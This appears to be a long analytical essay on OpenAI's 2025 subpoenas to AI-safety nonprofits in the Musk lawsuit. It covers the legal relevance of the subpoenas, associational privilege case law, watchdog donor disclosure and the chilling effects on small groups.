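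Encode's brief gave OpenAI a more specific reason to be interested in Encode. Kwon argued that an outside group that "inserts themselves into active litigation" becomes subject to standard legal processes. But the brief made less legal difference than Kwon's argument implies. OpenAI could have subpoenaed Encode for relevant documents without it, and filing it did not make Encode a party or remove any of its protections as an outsider.

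Kwon also said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Page replied by citing the funding statement in the brief, but that statement could leave out donors who support the organization as a whole, and their money may pay the salaries of the people who write the briefs. Page's stronger argument was that nobody has a general legal right to know who funds their critics, so OpenAI needed some reason to think that Musk was one of the donors.

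Finally, Kwon called the subpoenas routine and said they "don't assign fault or carry penalties." Companies often subpoena outsiders, but Page considered it highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit because it had filed an amicus brief. The journalist Timothy Lee, who had covered similar cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving this way. He called the tactics "scorched-earth," which Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought was a wild exaggeration. None of them had counted how often such subpoenas occur, so these are informed impressions.

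Kwon's argument justifies asking OpenAI's critics whether Musk had funded or coordinated with them, but not demanding messages that neither Musk nor anyone working for him sent or received.

### What the court decided in August 2025

In the month's first important ruling, on August 12, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI's counterclaims proceed, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*. In the same order, which The American Bazaar quoted, she dismissed several claims that Musk had rewritten and refiled. OpenAI's allegation of a harassment campaign therefore remained part of the case, and evidence about who had helped Musk could be relevant to it. The judge had not found that any harassment took place, because at that stage a court assumes the allegations are true and considers only whether they would be enough to win.

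The dispute over discovery went worse for OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI told the court on August 21 that Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg about the offer. It then asked the court to make Meta hand over its records, and Meta replied that OpenAI should get them from Musk and xAI.

According to Reuters, Musk's lawyers said he and xAI had already produced their documents about the offer, and that OpenAI's "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the case. OpenAI answered that its requests were targeted and covered weeks rather than years. It also said Musk's side had explained the lack of documents by claiming that the people involved had mostly talked instead of writing to each other. If so, OpenAI argued, it had even more need to question them under oath.

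The court initially allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's attempts to acquire the company, but by August 29 a magistrate judge had blocked further discovery on the offer and any part Meta had played in it. Koenig reported that these subjects "must wait." Field reported that the judge reconsidered after seeing how much discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening."

The ruling postponed inquiry into Musk's offer but did not cancel or narrow any nonprofit's subpoena. It concerned the offer and Meta, although Mowshowitz wrote as though the judge had rebuked OpenAI for its demands on Encode. It is unclear whether the judge had seen the nonprofits' subpoenas, and no judge appears to have decided whether OpenAI could demand Encode's donor list or its messages about SB 53.

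Still, the ruling weakened parts of those subpoenas. One of the nine requests to Encode concerned the offer, and two covered contacts with Meta. If OpenAI couldn't yet get records of the offer from Meta, it had little hope of persuading a judge to make a three-person nonprofit search for them. The judge's complaint should also have prompted OpenAI to narrow its other demands. Yet five weeks later it served another broad subpoena on the Future of Life Institute.

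The offer was still a side issue when the case reached trial. Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* that Musk's lawyers accidentally opened the door to evidence about it in April 2026, when they failed to object to a document during his cross-examination. Without that mistake, the jury might have heard very little about the offer, which had been argued over for two weeks the previous August.

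### Encode and the Future of Life Institute

OpenAI had better reasons to question these two groups than most of the others. Encode had supported some of Musk's arguments in court, so requests about its contacts with him were relevant. By Calvin's account, they were also easy to answer.

The request for the names of every donor is harder to defend. OpenAI's best argument is that Musk could have given money through an intermediary. Encode might then have honestly denied receiving anything from him, and OpenAI would have needed a full list of donors to trace the money. But OpenAI could have asked only for large gifts made after Musk first sued in February 2024, or offered to show the names only to its outside lawyers. The request that Kwon published had no minimum amount or start date, so it would have covered even a $20 gift to the student group that Sneha Revanur was running at 15.

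OpenAI also had little need for everything Encode had ever written about OpenAI's structure. Other requests already covered Encode's dealings with Musk, his companies and his representatives, including his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, so the additional documents would mostly have been ones that did not involve Musk. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI already had the records of its own governance.

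Musk gave the Future of Life Institute at least $10 million, most recently in 2021. The institute organized the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and OpenAI had described Musk's support for that pause as part of his campaign. Questions about how the letter came about and whether Musk had since offered more money were relevant to the counterclaims.

However, the dates weaken the suspicion that the gifts bought opposition to OpenAI. Musk's last known gift came about two years before he founded xAI and three years before OpenAI's restructuring plan became public. A subpoena limited to the institute's contacts with Musk since early 2023 would have covered everything in the counterclaims that could plausibly involve the institute. The institute could afford lawyers more easily than Encode could, so the subpoena was probably less of a burden on it.

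### The Midas Project, Ekō and the others

OpenAI could point to neither a court filing nor a gift in the Midas Project's case. Kwon explained the subpoena by saying that the group had campaigned against the restructuring, but every recipient had done that, and it gave no particular reason to suspect Musk's involvement with this one. The public evidence suggested that he was not involved. Six months before the subpoenas, the Midas Project's Seoul Tracker had listed Musk's company xAI among those that had not kept all their safety promises. Musk could in theory have funded a group that criticized his own company, but that seems unlikely.

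Ekō was an even less likely ally of Musk because it had campaigned against him. Page said that Encode and LASST, the legal advocacy group, had also publicly criticized Musk.

OpenAI could still reasonably have asked these groups whether Musk funded them. It couldn't know the answer in advance, and any of them could have replied in a sentence. Instead, OpenAI asked the Midas Project for everything the group had on OpenAI's structure. Johnston, the group's only employee, would have had to search for it all himself.

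OpenAI subpoenaed Johnston as well as his organization. Lawyers have an ordinary reason to do this, since people often discuss their work on personal phones that their employers don't control. But at a group with one employee, the same person would have had to look for mostly the same messages for both subpoenas.

A request for documents was a fair way for OpenAI to check the San Francisco Foundation's claim that it had no relationship with Musk. But the foundation's Judith Bell told Field that OpenAI seemed to be trying to learn the foundation's strategy on the restructuring. Knowing a critic's strategy would have been useful to OpenAI whether or not Musk was involved.

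OpenAI at least had a specific reason to suspect the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. The Tesla Place clue was worth checking, even though it led nowhere.

### The requests about state bills

The requests about legislation are the hardest to connect to the lawsuit. OpenAI did not mention any state bill in its counterclaims, and both of its claims rested on Musk's offer. SB 53 also applied to large developers in general, so any secret funding from Musk would have supported a law that could bind xAI too.

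Kwon said OpenAI had been asking who paid for Encode's work on both SB 53 and the lawsuit. It was not absurd to suspect Musk, who had publicly endorsed SB 1047, the earlier and stricter bill, in 2024. But US courts generally protect people from liability for genuine lobbying, even when they lobby to hurt a competitor. Proof that Musk had paid for the SB 53 campaign would therefore have added little to OpenAI's claims, except perhaps as evidence of his motives.

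AB 501 was closer to the dispute because it might have blocked OpenAI's conversion. If Musk had been behind the bill, his involvement would have fit OpenAI's account of a campaign to stop the restructuring. OpenAI had some reason to ask LASST whether Musk was involved, but it didn't need all of the group's documents about the bill to find out.

Kwon said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, which explains the word "all" but not the choice of subject. He also pointed out that Johnston's subpoena didn't mention SB 53, but this makes the choice look more deliberate, because the bills OpenAI asked about differed from group to group. Someone had apparently looked at what each group lobbied for and adjusted the list.

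Because SB 53 was still before the legislature, Encode's messages with legislators could have shown which legislators had doubts and what compromises the bill's supporters would accept. Its messages with former OpenAI employees could have shown who was helping. There is no evidence that OpenAI asked for the documents for these reasons, but it is much easier to see how the documents would help a lobbyist than how they would help in Musk's lawsuit.

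### What outside lawyers thought

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, found it "really hard" to see why Musk's possible funding of the nonprofits would matter to the lawsuit, especially when the suggested links were so speculative. He told Field that the groups would have to search their records extensively, and that fighting the subpoenas could cost as much as complying. He said such demands might be appropriate between two huge companies but were oppressive for nonprofits, and compared them to Musk's own lawsuits against nonprofits that criticized X. Sean Eskovitz, another outside lawyer, was also concerned about how broad and burdensome the demands were.

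Grimmelmann may be too strict about relevance, because OpenAI had accused Musk of a long campaign of harassment, and secret payments from him to its critics would have been evidence of one. Grimmelmann's point about good faith is stronger. He said OpenAI could have offered to pay the groups' legal fees, which would have removed much of the burden at trivial expense to the company.

Ray Seilie, also an outside lawyer, was more inclined to believe OpenAI. He noted that the company had not demanded depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath, and took this as a sign that it sincerely wanted information. A federal deposition can last seven hours, and a witness needs a lawyer to prepare for it, so demanding one would have been a harsher step if OpenAI had mainly wanted to frighten Calvin or Johnston.

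This is a fair point, but the lack of depositions could also mean that OpenAI had little interest in the answers. That August, its lawyers told the court that they needed depositions because Musk's side had mostly communicated by talking. If OpenAI had seriously believed that Musk was directing Encode, it had the same reason to expect that documents would not show it.

OpenAI's failure to enforce the subpoenas is similarly ambiguous. The company asked a judge to make Meta produce documents but apparently never sought such an order against any of the nonprofits. The late August ruling may have convinced its lawyers that they would lose. The groups' denials may have satisfied them, though this is hard to reconcile with Kwon's complaint in October that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. It is also possible that the documents never mattered much to OpenAI.

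### Motive and effect

Lee suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired lawyers who always behave aggressively and had failed to supervise them. The rest of the case gives this some support. On July 29, Gonzalez Rogers threw out some of OpenAI's defenses and criticized both sides in a suit that Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* called "over-litigated." Lawyers who fought Musk over everything might have sent sweeping demands to small nonprofits without much thought.

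The lawyers' carelessness is a less convincing explanation for the SB 53 request, because someone had to choose that subject. It also doesn't explain why Kwon, after reading the criticism, defended the subpoenas instead of saying that the lawyers had gone too far. But he published the requests himself, which would have been strange if he thought they exposed an improper plan.

Critics also noted that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has a reputation for ruthless political tactics. Nothing public connects him to the drafting of the subpoenas, so his reputation is weak evidence that they were meant to intimidate.

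The most likely explanation is that OpenAI sincerely suspected Musk and that its lawyers used this suspicion to ask for far more than it justified. The SB 53 request is the best evidence of another purpose. An internal email about why the lawyers included it would resolve much of the dispute, but none has become public.

OpenAI's motive matters less to the recipients of the subpoenas than to anyone judging the company. Page, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the subpoenas were either a fishing expedition or deliberate intimidation, and that either would be a tax on criticizing OpenAI because lawyers are expensive. A group's fear or legal bills therefore can't show what OpenAI intended, and neither can Johnston's statement that the subpoenas had failed to intimidate him.

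The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch thought OpenAI had overreached but gave it credit for using the courts, where others can examine and criticize what it does. In this case, the courts provided less of a check than his argument implies, because no judge appears to have considered whether OpenAI had a right to the nonprofits' documents.

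## Donor privacy and donor disclosure

Readers of a watchdog's report have good reason to ask who paid for it. They would probably check the evidence in a harsh report on OpenAI more carefully if they learned that a large Google shareholder had funded it. But disclosure can also harm donors. An OpenAI engineer who gave $500 to the Midas Project might worry about losing a promotion. A former employee who gave the group only information might worry about a lawsuit if named. Sources have a stronger claim to secrecy than large donors, because readers can often check a source's information against other evidence but can't account for the possible bias of a donor whose identity is hidden.

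### Who sees the names

A group that chooses to publish its donor list tells donors so before they give. Anyone who doesn't want to be named can decline, so the group may lose some money, but it doesn't break a promise to anyone.

Disclosure to a regulator is more limited than disclosure to the public. A charity such as the Midas Project generally has to name donors of $5,000 or more to the IRS on Schedule B, an attachment to Form 990. The names aren't made public, but donors have to trust officials not to leak them. Since 2020, 501(c)(4) groups such as Encode haven't had to send the IRS these names, though they must keep a record of them.

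When a group has to disclose its donors in a lawsuit, it doesn't control when the names are disclosed or who sees them, and the recipient may be the company its donors fear most. A judge can issue a protective order that lets only the company's outside lawyers see the names. Without one, the company's executives can usually see them too.

A donor could therefore reasonably accept the tax authority knowing about a gift but object to OpenAI knowing. A group can also believe in transparency and still withhold donors' names from OpenAI's lawyers, although that position is harder to defend if the group withholds the names from everyone.

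### Four cases on associational privilege

Associational privilege lets a group resist a demand for the names of its members or donors, or for its internal strategy, if disclosure would discourage people from taking part. US courts derive the privilege from the First Amendment. The other side can overcome it by showing a strong enough need for the information.

The privilege began with *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the NAACP, the country's leading Black civil rights organization, from the state for failing to register as an out-of-state corporation. A state court ordered it to produce the names and addresses of its Alabama members. The NAACP handed over most of its other records but withheld the membership list, and the court fined it $100,000 for contempt.

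The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the fine. The NAACP had shown that members had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence when their names came out, so Alabama needed a compelling reason to demand the list. It had none because the names had little bearing on whether the NAACP should have registered. Alabama argued that private citizens, not the state, carried out the reprisals. The Court rejected this argument because the state's order would have exposed members to those reprisals.

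*Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) is the closest precedent to OpenAI's subpoenas because private parties wanted the documents. Two same-sex couples were challenging Proposition 8, which had banned same-sex marriage in California, and they asked the measure's official sponsors for their internal campaign messages. The sponsors had joined the lawsuit to defend the measure. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied a test in two steps:

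1. The group must show that disclosure would probably lead to harassment, lost members or some other discouragement of its supporters.
2. The party seeking the documents must then show that they are highly relevant, which is a stricter standard than ordinary discovery requires. The request must be carefully tailored, and the information must be unavailable elsewhere.

Campaign leaders swore that disclosure would make them less willing to take part in future campaigns, and the court found this sufficient for the first step. The couples failed the second step, so the sponsors kept their internal strategy messages private.

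In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to strike down California's entire requirement that tens of thousands of charities give the state attorney general their Schedule B every year. California had promised to keep the forms confidential but had accidentally posted close to 2,000 of them online. The Court ruled that a state must have an important interest in such information and must tailor its demand narrowly to that interest. Detecting fraud was an important interest, but California had hardly ever used the forms to start an investigation, and it could have asked a particular charity for its donors when it had a reason to investigate.

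In 2023 New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed 28 categories of documents from a single group, First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that opposes abortion. According to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026), he wanted the name, address, phone number and employer of every donor except those who gave through one particular webpage. According to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court* (2026), the state planned to contact some of these donors to find out whether they had wrongly believed that the centers provided abortions.

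First Choice sued in federal court, but the lower courts said it had suffered no injury because no state court had yet forced it to comply. On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the burden on a group's rights arises "not just when a demand is enforced, but when it is made." Neither the state's promise to keep the names confidential nor the exception for one webpage removed the injury. Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026) notes that the opinion compared New Jersey's demand with Alabama's.

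First Choice won the right to challenge the subpoena immediately. The US Supreme Court didn't decide whether New Jersey could ever have the donors' names, and its formal judgment, *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), returned the case to the appeals court in June. Not all of the group's supporters shared its politics. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative charity, reports in *9-0 Supreme Court Again Recognizes Disclosure Harms the Freedom of Association* (2026) that it filed a brief on the group's behalf. One justice also drew on a brief from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which supports abortion rights.

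### Applying the privilege to a company's subpoena

The First Amendment restrains the government, and OpenAI is a private company. First Choice sued New Jersey's attorney general under a civil rights statute that covers state officials, so Encode couldn't have brought the same kind of suit against OpenAI. But a judge who orders a group to obey a company's subpoena is using government power, so Encode could have raised the First Amendment privilege in its written objection, and again if OpenAI had asked a judge to enforce the subpoena.

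*Perry* would not necessarily have governed the dispute, even though Musk's case was in California. Enforcement would normally have started near the recipients, in Oklahoma for Tyler Johnston and probably in Washington, DC, for Nathan Calvin, where OpenAI served him, according to Al-Sibai's *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI*. Courts in those places don't have to follow Ninth Circuit decisions such as *Perry*. The appeals court that covers Oklahoma held in *Grandbouche v. Clancy* (1987) that judges in private lawsuits should weigh the information's relevance and nature, the need for it, and whether it is available elsewhere. These considerations are much the same as those in *Perry*, but the judge has more freedom in balancing them.

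Under *Perry*, Encode would probably have protected its full donor list. It could have asked a few donors to swear that they would stop giving if OpenAI learned their names. OpenAI would then have needed a carefully tailored request, and its demand for every donor was too broad to qualify. A request limited to gifts from Musk or his representatives would have been much more likely to succeed, though OpenAI would still have had to explain why it couldn't get the information from Musk himself.

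*Perry* protected private messages among the people who planned a campaign's strategy, so it would probably have covered discussions of SB 53 among Encode's staff. Encode's messages to legislators and students would have been harder to protect. Later in the *Perry* litigation, the trial court ordered two nonparties that had campaigned against Proposition 8, the ACLU and Equality California, to produce campaign documents they had shared outside their core groups. The Ninth Circuit dismissed their appeal because nonparties normally can't appeal such an order until a court has held them in contempt.

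The *First Choice* ruling came too late for the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, but it could help the next group that a company subpoenas. A lawyer's subpoena carries the court's authority and the threat of contempt, so a nonprofit can argue that the subpoena discourages donors from the day it arrives. A judge might reply that the Supreme Court was concerned with officials who can punish a group, and that a company can't do so without a judge's help. Either way, the ruling doesn't give a group a quick way to sue a company.

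### The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

The fight over the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity illustrates both sides' complaints. The group was new in early 2025, when it sponsored AB 501, a California bill that could have stopped OpenAI's restructuring. Assemblymember Diane Papan introduced the bill in February. By mid-April she had replaced its contents with provisions on aircraft liens (creditors' claims on planes), according to Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*. Papan said she needed more time to work on it.

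OpenAI still wanted to know who was behind the bill. Its lawyer, Ann O'Leary, wrote to the Coalition that its public positions echoed Musk's and asked for a meeting and a list of its funding sources. Coalition spokesperson Becky Warren replied that the group was "not funded by Elon Musk," according to the POLITICO report *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025). She called it a grassroots organization and named two of its funders: Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and the family of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in November 2024.

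Warren said these were among the funders but did not name the others or say how much each had given. Public records couldn't provide this information because the Coalition was too new to have filed a tax return, and a return would probably have omitted the funders' names anyway.

Both named funders had some connection to Musk's dispute with OpenAI. Lessig represented twelve former OpenAI employees who filed a brief supporting Musk's challenge, and Balaji's family had asked Musk to look into his death. These connections were public. They show that the funders agreed with Musk or wanted his help, but they don't suggest that he paid for the Coalition's work.

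The name of Tesla Place, LLC, which owned the house where the Coalition's president lived, was even weaker evidence of Musk's involvement. OpenAI could have checked who owned the company before drawing that inference. But the Coalition made such guesses more likely by naming only some of its funders. Warren's denial would also have been more convincing if it had covered Musk's companies, his associates and anyone else giving on his behalf.

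In mid-2025 OpenAI filed a complaint against the Coalition with California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's campaign finance and lobbying rules. The complaint followed OpenAI's attempt to subpoena the group, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). It alleged hidden ties to Musk and "multiple violations" of the Political Reform Act, which requires organizations to report their lobbying.

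A complaint to a regulator was a more defensible way to pursue the question than a broad subpoena. Officials with no stake in the dispute could decide whether there was anything to investigate, and OpenAI had no automatic right to see what they collected. The Coalition's constitutional position was also clearer against the commission than against OpenAI, because the rulings in *Bonta* and, later, *First Choice* would have applied directly if the commission had demanded the names of all the Coalition's donors.

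The complaint's outcome is unclear, and the commission does not appear to have announced a finding. Ballotpedia (2025) reported that by December 2025 the Coalition and Balaji's mother, Poornima Ramarao, had filed a proposed ballot measure to create a Charitable Research Oversight Board within California's Department of Justice.

OpenAI raised the same suspicion again in early 2026, when it questioned whether a man named Oldham, who had filed AI ballot measures on the same day as Ramarao, was connected to the Coalition. Oldham said he had never heard of the Coalition. He withdrew his measures in late February, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI," according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic also opposed the measures and denied any link to them. SFist called the Coalition anonymous, but that is an exaggeration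 because its president and two of its funders were publicly known.

### Whether watchdogs should open their own books

Groups that demand openness from developers invite charges of hypocrisy when they hide their own donors. O'Leary accused OpenAI's critics of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them," The Decoder reported. According to Al-Sibai, she was interested in funders with stakes in competitors, potentially including two Anthropic investors, Dustin Moskovitz and eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Readers with no sympathy for OpenAI might also want to know who funds its critics.

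In 2026 OpenAI also secretly funded an advocacy group, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which promoted a California child safety bill that OpenAI backed, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. Some of the people involved did not know that the money came from OpenAI. This makes OpenAI a poor judge of other groups' transparency, but it doesn't excuse a watchdog that conceals its funding.

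The watchdogs' best reply is that developers have more power and owe the public more. OpenAI's products affect people who never agreed to use them. Its founding documents also permanently committed its assets to a charitable purpose, as a state official reminded the company in a letter quoted in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. AI companies and their leaders can also spend far more on politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that before the 2026 midterm elections they had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and "dark money" groups, which don't reveal their donors. That is about 130 times what Jaan Tallinn's fund recommended for the four watchdogs in 2024 and 2025.

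When the Midas Project claims that a company missed a deadline, readers can look for the missing document themselves, whoever funds the group. This is a good argument against making a small charity publish every donor's name. Readers can't inspect an unreleased AI model in the same way, so they depend much more on what its developer discloses.

A watchdog can't defend donor secrecy by pointing to its own small size if the donor owns shares in a rival of the company it criticizes. Suppose an investor with $50 million in Anthropic secretly gave a watchdog $100,000 to campaign against OpenAI's restructuring. The investor would gain if the campaign hurt OpenAI, and readers would think they were hearing from an independent critic. The secrecy would be protecting a rich person with a financial interest in the outcome. Even if the campaign were right about the restructuring, its audience would be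 missing a fact that most people would consider important.

The reply is also weaker for groups that try to change laws or win elections, because they are seeking power themselves. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* made this criticism of people on the watchdogs' side. It acknowledged that the industry-backed super PAC Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a group with undisclosed donors, but noted that this isn't the super PAC's main way of influencing elections. Encode, though not a super PAC, lobbies for bills that bind developers, so legislators have a reasonable interest in knowing whether any of those developers' investors fund its work.

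### Disclosing some donors but not all

The usual compromise is to name donors who give more than a set amount. This makes sense because a large donor has more influence over a group and, if rich, is often harder to punish. Jaan Tallinn, for example, needs less protection from OpenAI than an OpenAI engineer who donates.

A sensible policy would name anyone who gave more than 5% of a group's income or $50,000, whichever was lower. A fixed threshold alone can miss major donors to small groups. At a group with an income of $200,000, someone who gives $30,000 supplies 15% of the budget, but a $70,000 threshold would not reveal that donor. A 5% threshold would, but at a group with an income of $5 million, it would hide gifts of just under $250,000.

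Donors can get around a disclosure threshold by splitting a gift among relatives or companies, so a watchdog should add such gifts together. Donor-advised funds are charitable accounts whose holders recommend where the money goes. They are a harder problem because the recipient may see only the name of the institution that runs the account. A watchdog could refuse large gifts from these accounts unless the institution tells it who recommended them.

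A group can also certify that it received no money from certain donors. The Coalition could have published a signed statement that it had received nothing from Musk, his companies, his employees or anyone acting for them. That would have answered OpenAI's main question without identifying any donors. A watchdog that grades several developers could more usefully state how much of its income came from people with shares in any of them. An outside accountant could check that figure against the full donor list and publish only the result.

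The group can only certify what it knows, so its certification could miss a gift made through an intermediary. It could reduce this risk by asking its largest donors to confirm in writing that the money was their own. A donor could still lie, but OpenAI would have had a specific statement to test instead of a reason to demand every donor's name.

Federal courts have considered a similar compromise for groups that file amicus briefs. In 2024 their rules committee proposed requiring groups that file in an appeals court to disclose whether a party to the case had supplied at least a quarter of their revenue in the previous year. This rule would identify a group that depended heavily on Musk in a case he had brought, but not one that depended on an investor in Anthropic, which was not a party to Musk's lawsuit.

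The hardest donor to handle is a large donor who works for an AI developer. Readers should know about the employer, but publishing the name could end the donor's career. The watchdog could disclose, for example, that a Google DeepMind employee supplied 12% of its income, without naming the person. At a small company even this might identify the donor, so the watchdog should agree on the wording with the donor before it accepts the money.

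## What legal pressure costs a small watchdog

A chilling effect occurs when someone gives up lawful speech or activity for fear of legal or other consequences. Proving one requires showing that the person would otherwise have spoken and that fear kept them quiet. Suppose Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project never publishes a planned report on OpenAI. If he dropped it because he feared another subpoena, that was a chilling effect. If he ran out of time because he spent the month talking to lawyers, the subpoena still stopped the report, but not by frightening him. If he dropped it because his evidence turned out to be weak, the subpoena wasn't the reason.

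Outsiders would see no report in any of these cases, and asking the group might not reveal why. A watchdog that wants to look tough will deny that anyone intimidated it, as Johnston did. A group that goes to court over a demand for its documents has an incentive to say it was intimidated, because it has to show harm.

Judges are wary of vague claims about chilled speech. Judge Edwards (2025), in *Media Matters v. Paxton*, discussed two that failed. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to an army surveillance program from people it had taken no specific action against. Decades later, an appeals court rejected Twitter's complaint about a Texas investigation because the company was too vague about how it had censored itself. The 1972 ruling makes it hard to sue over pressure aimed at somebody else, so groups that OpenAI never subpoenaed are unlikely to produce sworn evidence that they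 censored themselves. The effects on the groups it did subpoena are easier to trace.

### What the subpoenas cost the recipients

Lawyers' fees are the easiest cost to quantify. Nathan Calvin told Field that free legal help had saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Calvin is the only source for this estimate, but it is plausible, since a federal appeals court ruling on the subpoena to Legal Voice involved a $20,000 expense.

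A bill of that size would have hurt the Midas Project much more. The group took in less than $75,000 in 2024, so $30,000 in fees would have used up more than 40% of a year's income. Johnston found a lawyer, but it is unclear what the lawyer charged, if anything.

Free legal help is also unreliable. A recipient has at most 14 days to object, and some law firms would rather not oppose a company that might one day hire them.

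None of the groups appears to have published how many hours it spent. If Calvin and Johnston had each lost two weeks, Encode would have lost about 1% of its three employees' combined working time for the year, and the Midas Project about 4% of Johnston's. Those shares are small, but the loss would have come at a bad time, because SB 53 and OpenAI's restructuring were both still undecided.

The Midas Project's trouble with insurance may last longer. After the subpoenas, Johnston tried to buy insurance against legal costs. He told Field that every insurer refused, at least one citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He said being uninsurable is "another way of constraining speech." Futurism reported that he blamed news coverage of the subpoena for the refusals.

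Johnston is the source of this account, and no insurer appears to have confirmed it publicly. He also seems to have applied only after the subpoenas arrived. Even without the subpoenas, insurers might have refused to cover a one-person group that accuses large companies of misconduct. There is no evidence that OpenAI intended or expected the refusals.

If Johnston is right, though, the damage outlasted the subpoenas. Suppose a report has a 1% chance of provoking a lawsuit that would cost $500,000 to defend. An insured group might risk a $10,000 deductible, while an uninsured group with $50,000 in the bank would risk having to close. The uninsured group could sensibly drop a report it believed was accurate.

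The threat to confidential sources is better documented, because OpenAI's request covered Johnston's conversations with former employees. There is no report that OpenAI learned a source's name this way. But any former employee who read about the subpoenas would have learned that Johnston might need a judge's help to keep a source's name confidential.

The only evidence of personal stress is what the recipients have said. Calvin told Field that he was so surprised to find a sheriff's deputy at his door that he fist-bumped the man and told him to have a good night. The personal subpoenas also brought his and Johnston's private messages into the dispute, though neither man left his job over it.

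No donor to Encode or the Midas Project appears to have said publicly that they stopped giving for fear of being named. A donor who stopped for that reason would be unlikely to announce it, so the lack of such statements is weak evidence that none did. Jaan Tallinn had less to fear from being named than most donors, because his links to both groups were already public.

### Groups that OpenAI did not subpoena

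The seven known subpoena recipients are the ones that came forward. Any group that kept quiet out of fear would be missing from the count, so the seven are probably braver than recipients as a whole.

Groups that never received a subpoena could have read about the seven that did and decided to leave OpenAI alone, but the groups that are easiest to find challenged the company or its allies. The Tech Oversight Project had not reported a subpoena when Field wrote, and it attacked OpenAI's political allies in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations asked California's attorney general to revisit his agreement with OpenAI, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before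 OpenAI listed its shares.

These examples show that watchdogs are not generally silent about OpenAI. They are weak evidence about small groups, because a member of a large coalition shares the risk with dozens of others. People like Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch without an organization or a lawyer to support him, have the most reason to hold back.

Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch alone, stopped updating it in September 2025, the month after OpenAI's first known subpoenas. He does not appear to have received a subpoena or to have blamed the subpoenas for stopping, and he could have stopped for many other reasons.

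An anonymous survey would be more informative. Researchers could ask every group that signed the open letters about the restructuring which projects it had planned in mid-2025, which it dropped, and why. The answers would still depend on respondents' honesty and memory, but anonymity would give them less reason to try to look tough or harmed.

### What the groups did before and after

If fear had a large effect on watchdogs' work, we would expect the two that received subpoenas to have published less, chosen safer targets, or at least stopped criticizing OpenAI.

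| Group | Before August 2025 | After August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | Campaign against Cognition (2024); Seoul Tracker (February 2025); OpenAI Files (June 2025) | Allegation that OpenAI violated SB 53 (February 2026); article accusing four developers of breaking their own rules (2026); research on Leading the Future (spring 2026) |
| Encode | Brief in Musk's case; campaign over the restructuring; sponsorship of SB 53 | Public account of the subpoenas (October 2025); work on Illinois's SB 315 (2026) |

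The Midas Project continued to criticize OpenAI after insurers, by Johnston's account, refused to cover his group. In February 2026, it accused the company of breaking a state law that carries fines, an allegation OpenAI denied. This was riskier to publish than The OpenAI Files, which mostly compiled concerns that others had documented.

The spring 2026 research concerned Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to The Tech Oversight Project, the Midas Project found that the super PAC was behind a fake news site run by Republican lobbyists. The site used AI bots posing as reporters to look for damaging information about watchdogs and AI safety advocates. The Tech Oversight Project is a partner of the Midas Project, so its praise for the research isn't independent. But the choice of target suggests Johnston was still willing to anger people close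 to OpenAI.

Encode also kept working on laws that OpenAI would have to obey. Its campaign over OpenAI's restructuring is a poor test of the effect of legal pressure, because OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, leaving Encode with less to campaign against.

The clearest change in what Encode said came in the first two months, when Calvin kept quiet about the SB 53 request until the bill was law. The subpoena therefore delayed some speech, and legislators voted on SB 53 without knowing about the request. Calvin had waited for tactical reasons, though, and he later told the whole story.

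A list of publications can't rule out a smaller effect. Public interest in AI grew quickly in 2026, so without legal pressure both groups might have done more than before. If the Midas Project published ten reports in a year but would have published twelve without the subpoenas, a comparison with 2025 would not reveal the missing two. The group could also have softened a sentence or dropped a source in the reports it did publish.

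### Whether the publicity helped

The subpoenas also brought more attention to the two groups and to Johnston, whom few people outside the field knew of before August 2025. National news organizations covered the subpoenas, and the Future of Life Institute, which was also subpoenaed, interviewed Johnston at length on its podcast about the OpenAI Files and his response to OpenAI.

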